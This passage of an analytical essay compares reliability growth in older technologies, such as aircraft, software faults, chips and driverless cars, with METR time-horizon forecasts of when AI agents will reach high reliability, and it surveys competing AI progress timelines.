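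The last nines of reliability may also not be worth paying for. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo had so few cars because they were not economical, given the cost of the vehicles, their upkeep and the operations supporting them. In October 2026, Claims Journal cited reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000, which suggests that the company expects the economics to improve.

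### How software work differs

A self-driving car gets only one attempt at each junction, whereas software agents can usually retry before anyone relies on their work. The car can often slow down or stop when its software is unsure, although stopping was the problem during the San Francisco power cut.

The harm from a failure also varies much more in software than in driving. A mistake in a hobby project may waste a few minutes. Karpathy compares production code with driving because one error can leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, and he considers the worst case in software almost unlimited. Agents could also reach rare errors sooner. If a human driver makes a serious mistake once in seven years, 1,000 copies of a coding agent with the same error rate per working hour would together make one about every two and a half days.

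Karpathy expects software engineering to be harder than driving in some ways because it covers a much wider range of tasks. But a car has to respond within a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the model on board, while a coding agent can use a huge model and reason for hours. Another copy of the agent also costs far less than another car. A developer can sell a coding agent for low-risk work while it still fails often, then move on to banks and hospitals as it gains nines of reliability, whereas a robotaxi company needs most of those nines before it can carry passengers.

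## How reliability grew in older technologies

Engineers recorded how machines and programs became more reliable long before large neural networks existed. Many of their records follow a power law, as a language model's loss does, but reliability improved with hours of operation and repair rather than with compute.

### Duane's straight lines

Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, found that several different types of machine became more reliable at very similar rates during development. They included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to a manual from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS). At each failure, Duane divided the total running time by the number of failures so far. These averages lay close to a straight line on a log-log graph, so they roughly followed a power law. Many other engineers have since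 seen the same pattern, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

In Duane's model, the failure rate falls as 1/t^β, where t is the total running time and β is the growth slope. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives typical industrial slopes of 0.3 to 0.6. A tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about 46 times the running time at a slope of 0.6, and about 2,200 times at 0.3.

Running a machine improves it only if engineers find the cause of each failure and redesign the part. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, attributes the diminishing returns to less probable failures taking longer to appear. In the paper's own simple model, the failure rate becomes constant after a brief group of early failures, whereas on Duane's line it keeps falling.

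### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design faults. In 1984 E. N. Adams of IBM published a study of how often individual faults in the company's large programs caused errors. Its most dramatic result, cited by Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, was that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company can observe such rare faults because it has many customers. If 5,000 customers run a program all year, each of these faults will cause about one error among them on average.

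A software fault that causes each customer a failure about once in 5,000 years hardly matters alone, but 1,000 such faults would give every customer a failure about once in five years. Fixing any one of them would prevent only a thousandth of those failures. Adams thought that a typical user should usually leave a fault discovered late in a program's life unfixed until it caused trouble, because fixes can introduce new faults.

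Linger reports in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* that under 3% of the faults in large software systems caused nearly two thirds of the failures, and that the failure rates of individual faults varied by a factor of about 10,000. In a program with 1,000 faults, fixing the worst 30 would therefore remove nearly two thirds of the failures. If the other 970 contributed equally to the rest, programmers would have to fix about 680 of them as well to reduce total failures tenfold.

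Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which returns diminished steadily. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost 12-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This corresponds to a Duane slope of about 0.53, so a tenfold increase in the average time to the next failure would take about 80 times the running time.

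### How much harm the remaining faults can do

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit on the failure rate that doesn't require knowing how common each fault is. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of r per hour, and programmers remove it the first time it appears. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−rt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

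r × e^(−rt)

If r is large, the fault has almost certainly appeared and gone. If r is tiny, the fault does little harm even if it is still there. The worst rate lies in between. Differentiating with respect to r and setting the result to zero gives (1 − rt) × e^(−rt) = 0, so the worst rate is r = 1/t. A fault with that rate contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

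N/(et)

The table shows the expected contribution of a single fault, in failures per million hours:

| How often the fault causes a failure | After 1,000 hours | After 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 hours | 0.5 | practically zero |
| Every 1,000 hours | 368 | 0.05 |
| Every 10,000 hours | 90 | 37 |
| Every 100,000 hours | 10 | 9 |

The largest number in each column is for the fault that appears about once in the running time so far. With ten times the operating experience, the most a fault can contribute to the failure rate is a tenth as large, so each additional nine of reliability may require ten times as much experience as the one before. A program that starts with 100 faults will fail, at worst, about every 27 hours after 1,000 hours of use and about every 270 hours after 10,000.

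Most programs should do better than this, because they would reach the limit only if every fault had the same, worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003), argues that fault rates should vary enormously because of how programs branch. Some lines run only after a series of branches, each taken only some of the time. The probabilities multiply, so some lines run very rarely. For complex software, this variation makes the limit two or three times lower, but the limit still falls only tenfold for each tenfold increase in use.

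The same limit applies to Hutter's counting learner. If there are N possible kinds of case, its error rate after T examples is at most about N/(eT). Slopes as shallow as Duane's therefore can't last forever in a system with a finite number of faults.

They can last a very long time, though, if N is huge. With Wentworth's trillion possible sources of failure, the limit would stay above one failure an hour for about 42 million years of operation. The actual failure rate could be far lower, but the formula wouldn't guarantee that.

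### What the limit assumes

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that people keep using the program in the same way, that programmers fix every fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that removing one fault doesn't affect the others. All three assumptions fail in real projects, with different effects.

When users start using a program in a new way, they run into faults that earlier use never triggered, so the failure rate jumps and then declines again. Over a long period, the jumps average out if the same uses recur. If programmers need five failures to diagnose each fault, the limit becomes five times higher. An occasional bad fix does only temporary harm, because programmers will eventually find the new fault too. But if fixes keep adding faults, the failure rate can stop falling. Linger writes that it was not unusual for traditional software to reach a steady state in which new errors appeared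 as fast as programmers removed old ones.

A new version of a program can also be less reliable than the last. *Measurement of failure rate in widely distributed software* tracked a commercial product with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of customers. The average time between failures fell from about four years in one release to about two years in the next.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared their limit with failure records from several systems. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum, and the worst exception came from a bad fix. A telephone exchange sometimes did more than ten times better than the limit, but its reliability fell when engineers installed it at new sites. These tests are weaker than they seem, because Bishop and Bloomfield set N using faults that people had already found, whereas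 a real forecast would require estimating N in advance.

The formula also suggests that a system could gain a nine with less operating experience if it started with a tenth as many faults. In IBM's Cleanroom method, before anyone runs the code, programmers work through a mathematical argument that each piece is correct. Linger reports an average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines in all later testing, compared with 30 to 50 for traditional software entering its first tests. Linger worked for the IBM centre that promoted Cleanroom, and the comparison doesn't control for differences between projects or teams. If the figures are roughly right, though, a change of method achieved what would otherwise have taken about ten times the operating experience.

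### The limits of proof by testing

Even when a system is extremely reliable, it can be impossible to prove this by testing. As with the ARC puzzles, n tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule holds because a system with a failure rate of p has a probability of about e^(−np) of passing n tests in a row, and this drops to 5% when np is about 3.

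In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to test the safety of driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

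*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with an exact formula. Their figure of 8.8 billion miles does use the approximation, but it corresponds to about 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

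Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are only about the minimum of 275 million, and the company changed its software along the way. Littlewood and Strigini point out that any fix might introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out by testing seems to be another long run without failures. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need well over a year on a single version to drive that far.

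Aircraft face a much stricter standard. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But without other evidence, t hours without a failure justify only even odds of another t hours without one, so justifying even odds of a billion failure-free hours would take a test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

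A method's good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, and it has produced a sufficiently reliable system all n times it was used, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes.

These are limits on what a developer can demonstrate before release, and a system may be much more reliable than anyone can prove. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell telephone system's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, which is better than 99.999% availability. The network then had a large outage in January 1990.

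### Five technologies compared

Reliability models describe what happens when engineers keep finding and fixing faults in one system, but over decades engineers also replace the system. The histories below include fusion energy and processor speed, which are measures of performance rather than reliability, because people often cite them as examples of slow or stalled progress.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
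|---|---|---|
| Passenger deaths on airlines worldwide | 1 per 350,000 boardings, 1968–77 | 1 per 13.7 million, 2018–22 |
| Words that software gets wrong in phone calls | 27.4%, before neural networks replaced an older method in 2011 | 5.1%, 2017, on another set of calls |
| Working chips of 1 square centimetre | 37% with one defect per square centimetre | 90% with 0.1 defects |
| Energy from laser fusion at America's National Ignition Facility | about 0.05 megajoules, 2018 | 8.6 megajoules, 2025 |
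| Top speed of Intel's PC processors | 5 megahertz in 1978, 3,800 in 2004 | 6,200 megahertz, 2024 |

The airline figures come from the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague. They amount to a 39-fold improvement, or one nine about every 30 years. The pace was much the same in the most recent period, with no floor visible yet. Airlines achieved some of this by investigating each crash and fixing its cause, the process that Duane and Adams studied. They also adopted new methods, such as alarms that warn pilots of rising ground, collision-avoidance systems, flight simulators and better training in teamwork.

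Speech recognition improved slowly in the 2000s, while most researchers were refining the same statistical method. In 2011 a Microsoft team replaced part of that method with a deep neural network and cut the error rate on recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. Bigger networks and more data then brought further gains. The slow progress was therefore due to the method, not the task. By 2017 the best systems made about as many errors as professional transcribers, whose error rate Microsoft and IBM estimated at between 5.1% and 5.9%. Below that level, disagreement about what the speaker said could cause another plateau.

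Chip makers face a physical version of the long-tail problem, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. If defects are scattered at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a chip with an area of A square centimetres has none is e^(−DA). Makers raise this chance by tracking down one source of defects after another, but each new manufacturing process brings new sources. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of chips with an area of 1 square centimetre are flawless, but only about 45% of chips with an area of 8 square centimetres are. Makers have never eliminated defects, but designers include spare parts so that many defects don't stop a chip from working. Nvidia's H100, a large AI chip, has 144 processing blocks, and the main version uses only 132 of them.

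Laser fusion has had increasing returns. The National Ignition Facility opened in 2009 and spent years far below its goal. Its fusion output then grew more than 150-fold between 2018 and 2025, with only modest increases in laser energy, because researchers improved the fuel capsules and the shape of the laser pulse. Once the fuel gets hot enough, the reaction heats it further, so a small improvement near that threshold has a large effect on output. In December 2022, a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power station would need a much larger gain.

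Processor speed did stall, rising 760-fold in the 26 years to 2004 but only about 1.6-fold in the next 20. For decades, smaller transistors had allowed higher speeds without more heat per unit of area, but by the mid-2000s they no longer did. Transistors kept shrinking after this had stopped increasing speed. Manufacturers switched to putting several processors on each chip, and computers continued to get faster at work that they could divide among them.

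In four of the five cases, the largest gains depended at least partly on new methods. Chip defects come closest to showing steady improvement with the same methods, but even there designers changed what counted as a failure. These cases give some support to Kelly's view that each additional nine of reliability needs a new way of working, though Duane's machines followed a single trend line for long periods without an obvious break.

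### S-curves, experience curves and hindsight

Historians of technology often describe progress as an S-curve that starts slowly, rises quickly and then levels off. Processor speed fits this pattern well. Speech recognition looks more like two S-curves, with the second starting when neural networks replaced the older method.

It is hard to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve until progress has visibly slowed. Suppose two technologies start at a performance of 1 and follow the standard S-curve, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. When the first reaches 7.5, the second is at 7.9. Normal measurement error could easily hide that difference, and the same problem affects S-curves fitted to AI progress.

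Experience curves relate cost to the total number of units made. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour per aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.32, within the range of Duane's slopes, so halving the labour per aircraft requires building about 8.6 times as many aircraft in total.

If output grows by a constant percentage each year, a technology that follows a power law like Wright's also improves by a steady percentage each year. Annual airline passengers increased more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019, so each extra nine of reliability may have taken far more flights, investigations and money than the last, even though airline safety improved at a constant pace. The same happens in Novella's football field analogy if the team's speed keeps doubling.

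Hindsight biases all these comparisons. Someone who expects AI progress to continue can cite airlines, and someone who expects a stall can cite processor speed, because both outcomes are already known. Choosing cases at random would help, but the available records are themselves a biased sample. Companies rarely keep decades of data on products that failed early, so collections of experience curves contain mostly technologies that kept improving.

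The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of technology. Processor clock speeds stalled in 2004, but calculations per second showed no comparable stall. A fairer comparison would choose the technologies and measures first, fit each kind of curve using only the data available at some past date, and then check how well it predicted what followed.

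## Forecasts of when capability gains will level off

Most forecasts that put dates on AI progress extend a recent trend, such as the growth of METR's 50% time horizons. To predict when agents will be dependable, a forecaster also has to assume how often they fail on shorter tasks, and that assumption can change the predicted date by years.

### Turning nines into months

By November 2026, the best agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes both figures from The Information's account of METR's latest update. If GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has a 50% horizon of one week (meaning it completes half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours), when will an agent complete 99% of week-long tasks?

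If the hazard rate is constant, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so GPT-6 Astra would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. The 99% horizon would reach a week in July 2028, after the 50% horizon had grown 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings, or about 22 months. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) cuts the feasible task length by a factor of ten, so regaining that length takes another 3.3 doublings, or about a year.

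METR's own curve gives a much later date. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons at 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of 13.8. The curve's steepness, k, is therefore ln 4 / ln 13.8, or about 0.53. At the 99% horizon, success is 99 times as likely as failure, so the 50% horizon is 99^(1/k), or about 6,000, times as long as the 99% horizon. The 99% horizon would need 12.6 doublings, or about 45 months, to reach the length of the current 50% horizon.

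In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method. The 50% horizon is now about 12 hours and the ratio about 10. The table compares the possible curves, including Ord's Weibull curve and METR's hypothetical version of Opus 4.6 that never fails on tasks under 15 minutes:

| Curve | Growth needed to go from 50% to 99% | Doublings | Months | Months for each further nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
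| Constant hazard rate | 69 times | 6.1 | 22 | 12 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1,200 times | 10.2 | 37 | 20 |
| METR's curve, first estimates | 6,000 times | 12.6 | 45 | 23 |
| METR's curve, corrected | 2,100 times | 11.0 | 40 | 20 |
| METR's curve, easy failures removed | 99 times | 6.6 | 24 | 12 |

The last two rows differ only in how Opus 4.6 did on very short tasks, yet their dates are 16 months apart. Uncertainty about how long METR's tasks take people matters much less. ErnestScribbler found that it changes the doubling time by under 10%, which would change a 22-month interval by about two months.

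Nobody has tested any of these curves at 99%. Running METR's existing tasks more often would not help much, because an agent tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs of a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks. A proper test would need hundreds of new tasks.

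Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour a year later. If the hazard rate were constant, the 50% horizon would only have needed to triple between the two models, which takes about six months at the recent pace. It actually grew about 12-fold. This is weak evidence against the shortest estimate, because the 80% horizon depends so much on the choice of curve.

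The dates in every row also depend on the curve keeping its shape as agents improve. If an agent keeps failing 2% of tasks of every length because it misreads the instructions, its success rate can't reach 99% however long its 50% horizon grows, and any forecast date for reaching 99% will be wrong.

The forecast also depends on the starting horizon. On OpenAI's own work, the 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes, a gap that Naam emphasises. With a constant hazard rate and the same doubling time, those agents would need about 35 months to complete 99% of eight-hour tasks. Naam thinks the horizon is growing more slowly than that doubling time implies.

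### Why the start of an S-curve does not reveal its ceiling

Exponential growth has to stop somewhere, but as with older technologies, an S-curve fitted to the early part of the trend can't show where. Let E be the horizon that exponential growth would give at some date. An S-curve with a ceiling of C gives

horizon = E / (1 + E/C)

While the exponential's value E is much smaller than the ceiling C, the exponential and the S-curve differ by a fraction of about E/C. If the ceiling is 120 hours, the S-curve gives 12 hours when the exponential gives 13.3. That difference of 1.3 hours would be too small to detect, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a ceiling of 12,000 hours, the difference would be about a minute.

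Eleven months later, exponential growth would give 120 hours and the S-curve would give 60, half its ceiling. Even that gap would fit inside an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, although results from a series of later models would reveal the slowdown. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve: it has seen no slowdown, and small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. The lack of a slowdown so far is also only weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

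Time horizons might also rise sharply instead of levelling off. Cotra points out that people can rarely split an hour of debugging between them but usually split a year-long project into smaller jobs. If all large projects could be split this way, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

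The success rate that counts as "consistently" matters a lot. If a project consists of 50 such tasks and nobody checks them, an agent that gets each task right 80% of the time will complete the project about once in 70,000 attempts. An agent that gets each task right 99% of the time will complete it in 61% of attempts.

### Forecasts of faster progress

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, repeatedly revised its dates for AI milestones in 2026. One milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for reaching this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

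The group had based such dates largely on METR's time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described huge weaknesses in that method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They did not know how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether these horizons will start to double faster.

They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They subtract one, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and estimate how quickly the result doubles. Increases in uplift from 1.5 to 2 and from 2 to 3 each count as one doubling. This method avoids having to choose a success rate, but it introduces the problem of measuring how much faster people work.

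In November the group moved its dates much closer because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

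In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Once such a researcher exists, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

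Their methods give somewhat different dates for the AI researcher. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending workers' own reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

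Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall rate of progress would be such a large change. Capabilities grow through better methods and more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

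Better methods depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the amount of work, so doubling or tripling that rate takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

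Cotra thus already accounts for diminishing returns, but argues that AI supplies extra work fast enough to outweigh them. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check how rigorously METR's evidence tests this.

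Leaders of AI companies also give early dates, though for different milestones. OpenAI says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has probably begun. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's claim is hard to reconcile with Hong's tests, in which even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

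Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Hassabis has proposed a test in which an AI that knows only the science of 1911 tries to derive general relativity. Passing would be a remarkable achievement, but an AI could do it by succeeding once in thousands of attempts.

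### Forecasts of slower progress

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that it would take about a decade before agents could work like an employee or an intern. Karpathy's reasons included agents' inability to keep learning on the job, their poor use of computers, and experience of seeing earlier AI predictions fail. Agents have since become better at using computers, and Franzen describes GPT-6 Astra as working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. But the forecast was about dependable workers, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that much of the gap in dependability remains.

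Others expect capability gains to slow as compute, data and money run short, each at a different time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and AI companies' workforces to grow more slowly, before accounting for any help from AI.

Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that power and chip supplies would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. If most of 2026's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations, as McCandlish says, a single training run could still grow about 2,000-fold before reaching that level. This would take five and a half years if training runs grew fourfold each year.

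Text may run out sooner. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's limit for 2030. Developers can stretch the supply by reusing text or generating more, and reinforcement learning depends more on problems with checkable answers than on new text.

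Reinforcement learning, too, becomes harder to scale as its share of the training budget grows. When it makes up 1% of the budget, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total cost. When it makes up half, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Some forecasters therefore regard the fast growth since 2024 as a one-off gain and expect horizons to return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. There was no sign of that slowdown in November, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months.

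AI developers could run out of money before they run out of power or chips. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). If investors stopped covering such losses, scaling would slow even if larger models would still have made fewer errors.

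### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. After the estimate for Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only weeks later, Cotra conceded in March that the guess was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours.

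The new guess may be slightly high. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September, doubling every 3.6 months gives about 85 hours at the end of December.

AI 2027 at first expected progress to be too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post noted one of the larger misses, which was that the scenario's fastest curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. A year later, the group expected too little. Even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

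| Date | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Marcus: scaling is running out | OpenAI's pretraining loss fell seven times as fast from early 2026 | Too low |
| Early 2025 | AI 2027: 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 | Just over one hour in February 2026 | Too high |
| August 2025 | Newport: bigger models have begun to disappoint | The best 50% horizon rose from 3.5 hours to about a week in little over a year | Too low |
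| January 2026 | Cotra: 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by the autumn | Too low |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues: 1.7-fold speed-up by November very unlikely | METR's estimate implies about 1.7-fold | Probably too low |

The only forecast in the table that was too high was for the 80% horizon, while those that were too low were for pretraining, 50% horizons or the speed of research. We would expect this pattern if reliability lagged behind capability, but five well-known forecasts are far too few to show that it does.

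### Which forecasts need reliable agents

An agent that often fails can still be valuable if someone can recognise its successes. If each run has a 50% chance of success, at least one of seven independent runs will succeed 99.2% of the time. A developer who could always identify a successful run could pay for seven runs today instead of waiting 22 months for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time in a single run.

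Retrying is less effective when a model repeatedly fails the same tasks, but it can still help a lot on long tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but, by Cotra's account, only four reliably. A user who could test the results and retry could therefore get 14 tasks done, rather than the four they could count on from a first answer.

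Forecasts of new mathematics could come true with the least reliable AI, because Lean can reject failed proofs. Forecasts of faster AI research require somewhat more reliability. A developer can try 100 changes to a training method and keep the one that lowers the loss, but each experiment uses compute, and someone has to judge which ones are worth running. Newsroom America names choosing a new research direction as a task where reinforcement learning is hard to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Anthropic's research could therefore have doubled in speed even if its agents still failed often, as long as people kept choosing directions and catching mistakes.

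A superhuman AI researcher, as the AI Futures Project defines it, would have to work without people to notice when it mistakes its own faulty settings for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did at Epoch AI. Automating all white-collar work is harder still, because many errors would reach a customer, patient or court before anyone could check the work.

The waiting times in the first table apply to unsupervised work. Suppose agents can complete half of some kind of office work at the end of 2027, and an employer will remove the supervisor only when they can complete 99%. With a constant hazard rate, agents would reach 99% in late 2029, after 22 months. On METR's corrected curve, they would reach it in spring 2031, after 40 months. If progress became another 1.7 times as fast, these waits would shrink to about 13 and 24 months. If shortages of compute or money brought back the seven-month doubling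 time, they would grow to 43 and 77 months.
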